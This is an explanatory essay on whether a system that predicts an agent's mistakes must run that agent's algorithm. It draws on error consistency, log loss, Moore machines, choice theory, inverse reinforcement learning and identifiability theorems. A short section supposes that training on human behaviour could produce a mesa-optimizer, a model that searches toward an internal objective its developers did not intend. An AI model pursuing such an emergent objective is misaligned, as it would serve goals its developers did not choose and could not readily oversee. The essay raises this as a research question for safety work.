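# Does predicting an agent's mistakes require running its algorithm?

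## What it means to match an agent's mistakes

A predictor is a system trained or built to output the probabilities of an agent's next choice. The agent may be a person choosing between gambles, a chess player, a writer or another computer program. Agents make mistakes, and a good predictor has to predict those too. If players of a certain strength give away the queen one time in ten in some chess position, the predictor should give that move a probability of 10%, however bad it is. Researchers trained the Maia chess models, for example, to predict the moves people play rather than the best moves.

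A system that arrives at the right probabilities might follow the agent's own procedure, mistakes included, or it might use a surrogate process, meaning a different procedure that yields the same choices, including the errors, on a stated set of inputs. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about how to tell which of these a model is doing. The same problem now comes up with neural networks trained on records of human behavior, and the answer depends a good deal on what "match" and "same procedure" mean.

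### An agent that looks three steps ahead

An agent that chooses by search generates possible future actions, evaluates where they lead and compares the results. If such an agent looks only three steps ahead and picks the actions with the largest total reward within those steps, it will choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 5 in five steps, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find the 5. If the goal is to maximize total reward, this choice is a mistake, and the agent will make it every time.

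Suppose a different predictor has no horizon. It takes the size and delay of each reward, halves the size once for every step of delay, and predicts that the agent will choose the reward with the larger result. The delayed reward comes to 5 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.16, well below 1, so the predictor correctly predicts that the agent will take the reward of 1. This predictor uses a heuristic, a rule that maps features of the present situation to a choice or a score without exploring consequences.

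Raise the delayed reward to 100 and the two part. The halving rule gives 3.1 against 1 and predicts that the agent will wait. The agent still takes the 1, because a reward beyond its horizon makes no difference to it, whatever the size. At a delay of five steps they disagree about every reward above 32. They can also disagree when the rewards are perfectly ordinary, as the original choice between 1 and 5 shows once the delay varies:

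| Delay of the 5 | Value under the halving rule | Three-step agent | Halving rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.50 | waits | waits |
| 2 steps | 1.25 | waits | waits |
| 3 steps | 0.63 | waits | takes the 1 |
| 4 steps | 0.31 | takes the 1 | takes the 1 |
| 5 steps | 0.16 | takes the 1 | takes the 1 |

Two systems are behaviorally equivalent when they give the same output probabilities for every input in a stated set. The term means very little without that set, because someone who didn't test the three-step delay would report a perfect match.

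### From equal error rates to equal behavior everywhere

The least a predictor can share with an agent is its error rate. Two students who both score 70 out of 100 may have failed quite different questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure they call error consistency, which asks whether two systems go wrong on the same items. The difficulty is that two fairly accurate systems will agree on many items by luck. Suppose each is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58% by chance alone. The measure, Cohen's kappa, takes that out:

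kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when the two systems' errors are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. If they never fail on the same item, agreement drops to 40% and kappa to about −0.43.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to people and to convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image-recognition network. In one experiment, each person or network sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between pairs of people, but 0.068 between people and a common network called ResNet-50. CORnet-S, which its designers had modeled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Its mistakes were therefore much more like ResNet-50's than like people's, which accuracy scores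 alone could not have shown.

A low kappa is decent evidence of different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary condition for a shared strategy, but if errors are random slips spread evenly over the items, even two copies of one program will have a kappa near 0. A high kappa is weaker evidence of a shared strategy. They illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort differently but always return the same list. Kappa also records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two systems count as agreeing when one mistakes a cat for a dog and the other mistakes the same cat for a chair. For the five delays in the table above, kappa between the three-step agent and the halving rule is 0.62. This is a toy case, but it shows how easily a surrogate process can score well.

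A more demanding standard is the error distribution: for each situation, the probabilities with which the agent makes each possible choice, the wrong ones included. The usual score for this is log loss, the average negative log probability that a predictor gives to what the agent did. It splits into two parts:

log loss = entropy of the agent's choices + divergence of the predictor from the agent

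The entropy measures how unpredictable the agent is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they are identical. If an agent takes the smaller reward 80% of the time, its entropy is 0.72 bits per choice, and a predictor that outputs 80% has the same log loss. A predictor that outputs 60% has a log loss of 0.85 bits, of which 0.13 is divergence.

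So even a perfect predictor has a log loss above zero. Its loss equals the entropy of the agent's own choices, which is usually unknown. With thousands of repetitions of one situation, a researcher could estimate that entropy by counting the choices. But a chess position twenty moves into a game has typically occurred only once, and a single choice is almost no evidence of the probabilities behind it. A log loss of 0.85 bits might therefore come from a perfect predictor of an erratic agent or a mediocre predictor of a steadier one. This makes it hard to show that a model "fully" captures human error, because a model that has stopped improving looks much the same whether or not it has reached the lowest possible loss.

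The lowest achievable prediction error also depends on what information the predictor has. Suppose a person looks three steps ahead on tired days and six on rested days, with equal numbers of each. Offered a reward of 1 now or 5 in five steps, she wrongly takes the 1 on tired days because she doesn't look far enough ahead. A predictor given only the problem can do no better than a 50% error rate, or a log loss of one bit per choice, even if it matches her choice probabilities exactly. But if she faces the problem twice in one day, she makes the same choice both times. A predictor that treats the two choices as independent assigns half of its probability to mixed pairs, which never happen. If it could use her first choice, it could predict the second with certainty.

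That is why the joint distribution over repeated and successive choices is a stricter test than the probabilities for each situation taken separately. The pattern across choices is evidence of what produces them, in this case a horizon that changes from day to day. People show such patterns too. Geirhos and colleagues note that human observers' responses depend on earlier ones and that lapses may increase toward the end of an experiment. They advise shuffling the order of items for each participant, so that shared fatigue is not mistaken for shared strategy. A predictor of one particular person, however, also has to match the effects of that person's fatigue.

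A still stricter standard requires the same behavior in situations that nobody has yet observed. The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, gives an example of a program that could fail it. A box emits electrical pulses. A double spike regularly comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. A program that reproduces this behavior would be easy to write. But the box is transmitting English words in Morse code, where a single spike is *e*, a double spike is *i* and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", and it would disappear if the box sent German or French. The program could reproduce every recorded pulse, and we could still learn almost nothing from it about how the box works.

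Log loss gives little protection here because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose the choice between 1 now and 100 in five steps appears once in 10,000 cases, and the predictor gives a probability of only 1% to what the agent then does. This error adds less than a thousandth of a bit to the average loss. Such cases may be common after a distribution shift, when people use the predictor in situations that differ from those it was trained on.

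### What counts as the same procedure

A predictor can match an agent's behavior, and the process behind it, more or less closely. Algorithmic fidelity is a match in process, meaning that the predictor reaches its output by the same intermediate steps and representations as the agent. The standard vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can study an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the computational level as the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level as the representations and processes that approximate that solution, and the implementation level as their physical form, in neurons or in network weights.

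Marr's scheme helps explain why people expect mistakes to reveal so much about an agent's algorithm. Any competent method of adding will get 12 from 7 and 5, so the right answer is little evidence of which method was used. A wrong answer often comes from a shortcut or a limit in the procedure, so psychologists use error patterns, along with reaction times, as evidence about the algorithmic level.

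Matching an agent's mistakes is reasonable evidence of running its algorithm, but mistakes can have other sources. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. They attribute the difference to the model's training objective, which was to predict text, where 30 is presumably the more common number. This explains the errors at the computational level but doesn't show which steps the model took to count.

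The more general obstacle is that many different computations can lead to the same behavior, so a good fit leaves the underlying model badly underspecified, as Chemla and Nefdt (2024) stress in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*. They add that two systems that behave alike will both have to represent some features of the task. For example, the three-step agent and the rule "wait only if the larger reward is at most three steps away" both need the distance to the reward. Finding that distance inside a predictor would therefore not show that the predictor searches.

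Pylyshyn calls the two ends of the scale weak and strong equivalence. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the input-output behavior observed in the laboratory, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that generates this behavior. The philosopher Buller spells out the stronger condition in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs and every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one intermediate state of the other, with the same transitions between them.

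This is a very strict condition. Buller discusses a machine that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One program that does so computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another ends with + (2n − n) in place of + n. The outputs agree for every number anyone could enter, yet the second program passes through extra states, so the two are only weakly equivalent. (A third program that simply returned its input would match both on the numbers 1 to 5 and then give 6 where they give 126.)

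For many purposes the pointless detour through 2n would not matter. Requiring the same kind of algorithm is stricter than requiring the same function and looser than requiring the same steps. This standard is less precise, because somebody has to decide what makes two algorithms the same kind, but search is a fairly clear case. One could rewrite the halving rule as a program that explores the future one step at a time, discounting by half at each. On these two-reward problems it would make the same predictions as the heuristic at every size and delay, but it would search and the heuristic does not. It would also work more like the three-step agent than the heuristic does, even though it would make exactly the same wrong predictions about that agent.

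In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) use "strong equivalence" to mean that two systems share seven broad features of problem-solving activity, such as trial and revision or engagement with uncertainty. They rename Pylyshyn's stricter standard "hard equivalence", and take it to require the same basic operations as well as the same algorithm. They consider that standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, and they may well be right. But sharing the seven features does not show whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, so Pylyshyn's sense is the relevant one for that question.

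Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's behavior on tasks outside its training data better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. This test supports the conclusion of Richardson and colleagues, and researchers ran it by changing the model's inputs, without examining its internals.

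### Why the distinction matters for AI safety

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an internal objective. That objective emerges from training rather than being written down by anyone, and it may differ from what the developers wanted.

People plan, and they often make mistakes because they stopped planning too early or overlooked a reply. If a predictor can match those mistakes only by planning in the same way, then training it on human behavior will tend to produce a planner inside it, a concern that the AI researcher David Krueger has raised about imitation. If heuristics or stored answers are enough to match the mistakes, accurate prediction is not evidence of a planner. Krueger's concern does not depend on strong equivalence in Buller's sense. A predictor could differ from the human at every intermediate step and still contain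 a search with its own objective, and that search might run deeper than the human's.

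## Proofs that different algorithms can make identical errors

The question is partly mathematical, and researchers in automata theory, psychology, economics and machine learning have each proved, for some version of it, that matching an agent's mistakes does not require its algorithm. Their proofs rest on quite different assumptions. Some establish less than they seem to, because the supposedly different process contains the agent's own process.

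### Machines seen only from outside

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a device just by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state has a fixed output, and the current state and input determine the next state.

Suppose an agent works through a series of problems and gets every third one wrong. A machine that loops through three states, with the outputs right, right and wrong, reproduces this exactly. So does a loop of six states with the outputs right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong. In the larger machine, the first and fourth states are equivalent, because any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from either one. Merging all such pairs gives the three-state loop. Moore proved that merging always leads to a single smallest machine, apart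 from the names of the states, provided that every state can eventually lead to every other. There is no largest machine, because a loop can repeat the same pattern with any multiple of three states.

We can learn something about the agent from the smallest machine, because any machine that makes these errors forever must keep track, in some form, of its place in the cycle of three. This is an exact version of Chemla and Nefdt's point that systems which behave alike must represent some of the same features. But the machine could keep its place by repeatedly counting to three, or by counting all the problems so far and taking the remainder after dividing by three. Moore's description has one arrow from each state to the next and leaves out the computation in between. For a chess player, a single arrow might cover ten minutes of thought, including any search.

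Moore's other main result is that matching behavior in a finite experiment never guarantees matching behavior on all input sequences, unless the experimenter knows some limit on the number of states. An experimenter who watches the agent attempt 300 problems and finds 100 errors in the expected places might conclude that the agent is a three-state loop. But a machine with a few hundred more states could follow the loop for 300 problems and then get everything right. The same construction works for any finite experiment, because a machine can have enough states to last until the experiment ends and behave differently after that. It works even if the experimenter has many identical copies of the machine and tries a different input sequence on each.

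Experiments can also destroy the information they are meant to find. Moore described a four-state machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment reveals which state the machine started in. Whichever input the experimenter tries first sends two of the possible starting states into the same next state, and later inputs can't tell those two apart. A second copy of the machine in the same starting state would solve the problem. An experimenter has no second copy of a person, and a player who has already seen a position is no longer in the state she was in before.

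### A random choice or a wrong valuation

Moore's machines are deterministic, whereas a person who faces the same situation twice often chooses differently. Randomness adds another ambiguity, because it could enter when the agent values its options or when it chooses between them.

Two agents face a chess position with three possible moves, worth 2, 1 and 0. The first values all three correctly but chooses at random, with each move's probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. This rule, known as softmax, gives the moves probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The second agent misjudges the moves by adding a random error to each value, then always takes the move that looks best. If its errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, it chooses the three moves with the same probabilities as the first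 agent.

We can see why by turning the misjudged values into waiting times. If we raise *e* to the negative of a misjudged value, the result is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, at an average rate of *e* to the true value. The highest misjudged value gives the shortest wait. With three alarms at rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the fastest rings first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665.

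Psychologists knew these agents as two separate theories of choice. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces a random impression and that people pick the option with the strongest impression. Luce's Choice Axiom of 1959 constrains the choice probabilities directly, and softmax satisfies it. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with proving that the theories coincide when the noise in the impressions is Gumbel. Yellott considers two theories equivalent for a type of experiment if no possible result could lead us to reject one in favor of the other. By that standard, Luce's theory and Thurstone's theory with Gumbel noise are equivalent for choices from sets of any size.

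Yellott asked whether only Gumbel noise does this. Other distributions also match the Choice Axiom exactly if the experimenter always offers two options at a time, but only the Gumbel distribution does once there are also choices among three. Near-equivalence is easier to get. Suppose we replace the Gumbel noise with normal noise, scaled so that both agents choose correctly 73.1% of the time between options that differ by 1. For options that differ by 2, softmax chooses correctly 88.1% of the time and the normal version 89.1%. An experimenter would need around 4,000 choices to distinguish that gap clearly from chance.

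All this assumes that the misjudging agent draws new errors every time. If it misjudges a given position the same way each time, the agents are easy to tell apart by showing them that position repeatedly. The misjudging agent always repeats its move, while the randomizing agent makes the same move in both of two encounters only 51% of the time (0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090²), and in all of five encounters only 13% of the time. But if 1,000 players each have their own fixed misjudgments and each sees the position only once, about 665 will choose the best move, as they would if they all valued the moves correctly and randomized, so the two cases can't be told apart.

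The difference matters when someone modifies the agent. If we remove the random step from the randomizing agent, it plays the best move every time, because its values were already correct. The agent with fixed misjudgments has no such step to remove, and it keeps making the same mistakes.

### Errors flexible enough to fit anything

The errors in the Gumbel example have a fixed form, and a modeler who can choose the form can reproduce far more behavior. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, is a model of games in which each player estimates the payoff of every action with some random error and picks the action with the highest estimate. These estimates account for how often opponents actually choose each action, including by mistake. The model often fits laboratory behavior much better than the standard assumption of perfectly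 rational play, and some economists have proposed it as the new benchmark.

However, a good fit may not be evidence for the model. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, in any single game with a finite number of actions, the model can perfectly reproduce any choice frequencies that give every action a positive probability. This is possible even if the errors must average zero for each action. The proof also covers one person choosing alone.

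Suppose one action is worth 2 and another is worth 1, and people choose the worse one 90% of the time. An agent that is trying to pick the better action could make the same choices, although they hardly look like occasional slips. Suppose it values the better action correctly, but overrates the worse one by 1.5 nine times in ten and underrates it by 13.5 the tenth time, so that its errors average zero. Nine times in ten, it estimates the worse action at 2.5 and chooses it.

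Haile and colleagues show that requiring the errors on both actions to have the same distribution is not enough either, if the errors can depend on each other. Suppose the error on the better action is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6. The error on the worse action is the same number plus 1.2, except that values above 6 wrap round to the bottom of the range. Each error is then spread evenly from −6 to 6. But the worse action gets an advantage of 1.2, enough to overcome the true difference of 1, unless its error has wrapped round, which happens 10% of the time. The frequencies are again 90% and 10%.

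Nobody would seriously propose errors like these, and most applications assume independent Gumbel errors for all actions, which gives softmax again. Under that assumption, better actions must be more common than worse ones, so no choice of parameters could produce the 90%. But how much the assumption excludes depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions, one of which players almost never choose once the errors are reasonably small. The softmax model then allows almost any split between the other two, provided a particular one is at least as common as the other.

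A better test is to keep the errors the same and change the game. If the errors remain 1.5 and −13.5 but the true difference between the actions widens from 1 to 1.6, the model predicts that the worse action will go from being chosen 90% of the time to never being chosen, which an experimenter could check. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that data could contradict the model only if its errors are restricted in some way. Their version requires players to choose better actions more often, and to choose an action more often when its payoff rises and everything else stays the same.

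Real players' errors don't always fit such restrictions. Haile and colleagues note that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested a single fixed distribution of errors in 2002 and rejected it. In other experiments, the best-fitting errors changed as the players gained experience. A modeler can estimate new errors for each game, but this restores much of the freedom that made the original fit uninformative. If a noisy maximizer matches the error distribution in one situation, that is almost no evidence that the agent maximizes anything, so the evidence has to come from how the errors change between situations.

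### Which choices were mistakes in the first place

These examples took the value of each option as given. Researchers studying people usually have to infer what those people want as well as how they choose. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer both from behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone is not enough to infer both.

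They split an agent into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The policy states what the agent does in each situation. All of the agent's biases and limitations belong to the planner. They also make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that she already knows the whole policy, so that she can predict the agent perfectly everywhere. Even then, many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same policy. For the three-step agent, choosing between 1 now and 5 in five steps, they include the following:

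| Decomposition | Planner | Reward function | Is taking the 1 a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Maximizes total reward within three steps | The rewards the agent receives | Yes |
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | No |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Yes, and so is every other choice |
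| Indifferent | Produces this policy whatever the scores are | 0 for everything | No |

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy fits whatever reward function we attach to it. Reversing both parts of the intended decomposition also gives exactly the same choices: the agent dislikes rewards but picks, within its three steps, the plan it dislikes most.

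Behavior therefore counts as an error only relative to a goal, and we can't tell the goal from the behavior alone. Even in chess, where the point of the game is to win, a father who gives away his queen to his daughter may be trying to lose. In a similar example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She might be running an algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, because she wants the money. Or she might be running one that estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 50%, because she wants to flatter him by losing. Both algorithms lead her to call, although their goals are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the algorithm might reveal which goal she has, if we could be sure what its variables stood for.

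We can't identify the intended planner and reward function by choosing the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd decompositions in the table each add only a few lines to the policy, such as a loop that looks for the highest score, so they are close to the simplest possible. The mirror image is only two minus signs longer than the intended pair, so we can't use simplicity to tell those two apart either.

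This argument has some gaps. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language, and the intended pair could be the shortest of all in a language designed to make it so. It is also only a conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the odd ones. The grounds for it are that a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational, sometimes even with their own earlier judgment. The conjecture is more plausible for people than for my three-step agent, where it may well be false because the planner and goal fit into a sentence.

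Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior and simplicity don't determine how to label the parts of an agent, but they don't prove that a simple predictor could do without those parts. The indifferent planner ignores the reward function paired with it, but it still has to compute what the agent does. The shortest way to do so might be to search three steps ahead and add up the rewards, exactly as the agent does. The planner would then contain the agent's search and goal, even though the reward function paired with it is zero.

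Even if we know that an agent is rational and what it wants, we can be unable to tell what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In the situations it knows, the first treatment succeeds for 60% of patients and the second for 40%, so it chooses the first. Two different causal models of how the treatments and blood pressure affect the outcome fit everything an observer could record in those situations. But the models make different predictions if a separate drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a particular level. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds for 80% of patients and the second for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so a system that believed this model would switch to the second treatment.

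In this example, past behavior narrows the advantage that the system could believe the first treatment has under the new conditions, from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80. Because that range still includes negative and positive values, the system could choose either treatment. Both versions of the system follow the same procedure, maximizing the expected outcome, so even a predictor with the right algorithm may fail after a distribution shift because it has the wrong model of the world.

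### A different representation with a compensating process

In the 1970s, psychologists argued over whether people think in mental images or in language-like descriptions. John Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, claimed that behavioral evidence could not settle the question. A theory of thinking needs both a representation and a process that operates on it, and experiments test only the two together. If we change the representation, we can usually change the process so that the theory still predicts the same behavior.

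His construction requires a translation between the two representations that loses nothing in either direction. The mimicking system translates its own representation into the original one, applies the original process and translates the result back. For example, the original system might store ordinary numbers and the mimicking system their base-10 logarithms. To double 50, the mimicking system could turn 1.699 back into 50, double it and convert 100 into 2.000. It could also get the same result by adding 0.301 to the logarithm. Adding 50 and 30 has no such simple shortcut, so the system has to do something close to the full translation.

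The second system, which stores numbers as logarithms, can also copy the first system's mistakes. If the first system rounds every number to the nearest ten before adding, it will get 80 from 47 and 28 instead of 75. The second system can turn its logarithms back into 47 and 28, round them, add them and convert the 80 to a logarithm. Someone who knew only that the system used logarithms would not expect this mistake, because multiples of ten are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Rounding the logarithms themselves would produce errors that grow with the size of the numbers.

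Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth both raised roughly this type of objection in their 1979 replies to Anderson. The mimicking process may need far more time or memory than the original. It may also be contrived, with steps that serve only to reproduce a rival theory's results. For example, people take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles when the difference in angle is larger. A system that rotated an image gradually would do the same without any added steps. A system that stored each orientation as a number could find the difference in one subtraction, so it would need an artificial delay to match people's reaction times.

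Inefficiency and contrivance are reasons to think a theory less likely than its rival, but they don't refute Anderson's point that both fit. How much they matter depends on whether the system was under pressure to be efficient. His construction has a more serious weakness as evidence about what a predictor must contain, because the mimicking system applies the original process in the middle of every step. Unless the translation simplifies, as it does for doubling, the mimic contains the agent's algorithm plus some extra work. Buller's strict definition would count the two procedures as different because of the extra states, but someone worried about a planner inside a predictor would still find one.

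The softmax and Gumbel agents are a better counterexample, because neither contains the other's procedure and their choice probabilities are identical. They show that a perfect predictor doesn't logically have to run the agent's algorithm, though not that every agent has a practical substitute. A lookup table exists in principle for any finite set of situations, but one for chess would be far too large to build.

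Of these proofs, only Bellot and colleagues' example involves a system that learned anything, and it takes the learned model as given. Training a network selects one process from all those that would fit, under limits on the network's size, the amount of data and the computation available for each prediction. Those limits could rule out the contrived substitutes and leave something close to the agent's own method. But if the agent's method needs more steps than the network can perform, training could instead produce heuristics that make nearly the same errors.

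## When behavior does constrain the algorithm

We can infer something about how a predictor works from its behavior if we also know its size, its architecture or the range of problems it can handle.

### How large a lookup table has to be

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example of intelligent behavior without intelligent processing. He imagined a machine that holds a written conversation of limited length by looking up everything said so far in an enormous list of sensible conversations and giving the next line. Programmers wrote every line in advance, so the machine can converse as well as they can just by searching the list. A similar table could hold an agent's error distribution for every situation.

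The usual reply is that the table would be too big. Suppose an agent makes a yes-or-no choice based on 30 facts, each of which is true or false. The table needs an entry for each of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible situations. If a much smaller program predicts the choice correctly in all of them, it must be computing something from the facts.

Thirty facts make a rather weak case, because a table of a billion one-bit answers takes up about 134 megabytes and fits easily on a phone. But each further fact doubles the table, and with 60 facts it takes up about 144 petabytes. So the argument depends on how the number of situations in the particular task compares with the size of the predictor.

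Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes this comparison exact. A lookup table, in Harwood's sense, stores every input together with its output. For *k* inputs and their outputs, all different from one another, the table takes at least 2*k* × log₂(2*k*) bits, even with the best possible compression. For 1,000 inputs that is about 22,000 bits, so a program of 20,000 bits that gets them all right can't be a lookup table. Repeated outputs make the table smaller. If half the outputs are yes and half are no, the minimum for 1,000 inputs falls to about 13,000 bits.

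The test requires knowing the program's length as well as its behavior. Researchers can often apply the test to a network they have trained, because they know its size. But Harwood notes that ruling out a table doesn't show which function the program computes, since another function might agree on all the tested inputs.

It also doesn't rule out programs that contain a small table. One of Harwood's examples takes the last digit of a number and looks up that digit's square in a table of ten rows. Similarly, a predictor of a planner's errors could sort situations into a thousand types by a few visible features and return a stored error distribution for each type. This program would be far smaller than the full table and would return an answer even for situations nobody had seen before, but it would never look ahead.

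### Whether there must be an agent somewhere

Someone has to fill in the table, and the obvious way to find out what the three-step agent does in a billion situations is to run its search a billion times. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant had this in mind when he asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. By agent-like architecture he meant, roughly, a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that lead to the goal according to the model.

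In the longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in the history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Block's machine is an example of the second possibility, because the architecture is in its programmers. The third covers a program that prints every possible table, because someone would still have to pick the right one.

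Even if this version is true, we can't infer from it what is inside a predictor trained on human behavior. The people who made the recorded choices were planning, so the predictor already has agents in its history. To conclude that the predictor itself contains a planner, we would need a stronger claim that rules out the other two places an agent could be.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair and colleagues try to formalize such a claim. They start with a class of policies, which may or may not be agents. They imagine running every policy in many environments and discarding those that fall too far short of ideal performance or take too long to describe. The limit on description length removes lookup tables, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. They hope to show that the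 remaining policies must contain a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

This works only if the environments are varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left wall would solve every one. Altair and colleagues say they don't yet have a conjecture, let alone a theorem, because they haven't defined a measure of agent structure. They also allow that some policies might perform perfectly without any.

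Their approach is also a rather poor fit for predicting mistakes. The filter keeps policies that get good results in the world, so it might exclude the three-step agent, which takes a reward of 1 over a reward of 100. A predictor of that agent does well if it outputs the right probabilities, which it can do without steering the world toward any particular outcome.

### Networks whose function fixes their weights

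We can draw much stronger conclusions from behavior if we already know what kind of system produced it. In a ReLU network, each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where some unit switches on or off. Someone who examines the outputs closely enough can find the creases and try to work out the weights from them.

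In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert, and separately David Rolnick and Konrad Kording, proved that for some ReLU networks, the function a network computes determines its weights, apart from two trivial changes: reordering the units within a layer, and rescaling a unit, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. If an agent and its predictor both belonged to such a class of networks and gave identical outputs on every possible input, they would perform essentially the same computation, unit by unit.

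The result does not hold for every ReLU network, however. Suppose a network has to output the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, as a search does when it compares two plans. Here are two ways to do it:

*a* + max(0, *b* − *a*)

*b* + max(0, *a* − *b*)

Both networks always return the larger number. Each needs only three ReLU units in one layer, because two units can pass on *a* unchanged as max(0, *a*) − max(0, −*a*), and can do the same for *b*. Yet reordering or rescaling the units can't turn one network into the other. The creases produced by the units that pass a number on cancel, so they don't appear in the output.

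If we don't know the architecture, the weights are never unique, because adding a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged gives a deeper network that computes the same function. These theorems also cover only ReLU networks, while the agent whose mistakes we want to predict is usually a person. Finally, they assume that the two functions are identical, but a trained predictor only approximates the agent.

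### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

We might do better by trying to recover what an agent has to know instead of its whole algorithm. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at achieving goals that take many steps must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture. The model consists of transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

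Their proof is a procedure for finding these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot works in a building where a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to find that figure without looking at the door. We give the robot a goal it can reach in two ways, both of which involve pressing a button and then pushing the door ten times. If it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses the blue button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

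The button the robot presses shows which result it treats as more likely. When *k* is 6, blue is the better choice, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When *k* is 7, red is better, because the door has a 62% chance of opening seven times or fewer. So a perfect robot switches from blue to red at 7, and dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7.

Most agents are not perfect, so Richens and colleagues assume only a minimum level of competence. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the true transition probability is *p*, the error in the estimate is then at most

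√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make 21 sub-goals, one for the button and two for each push (reaching the door and getting the right result). For a perfect robot, the maximum error is 0.14 with ten pushes and 0.05 with 100. If the robot is only guaranteed to succeed a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9), the maximum error with 100 pushes is 0.14. So an agent that usually fails at long goals can still reveal a good deal about its environment.

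The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It requires an agent that sees the full state and doesn't randomize, which would exclude most people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two requirements. We then look for the point where red becomes more probable than blue. This works only if δ is below one half, because otherwise the robot could toss a coin every time and we would learn nothing from its choices.

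The goals can be simpler too. Cifuentes asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. A perfect robot would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row (34%) than on it failing to open once (30%), but would rather bet on the one failure than on four openings in a row (24%). Those two choices show that the probability of the door opening on each try is between 0.68 and 0.72.

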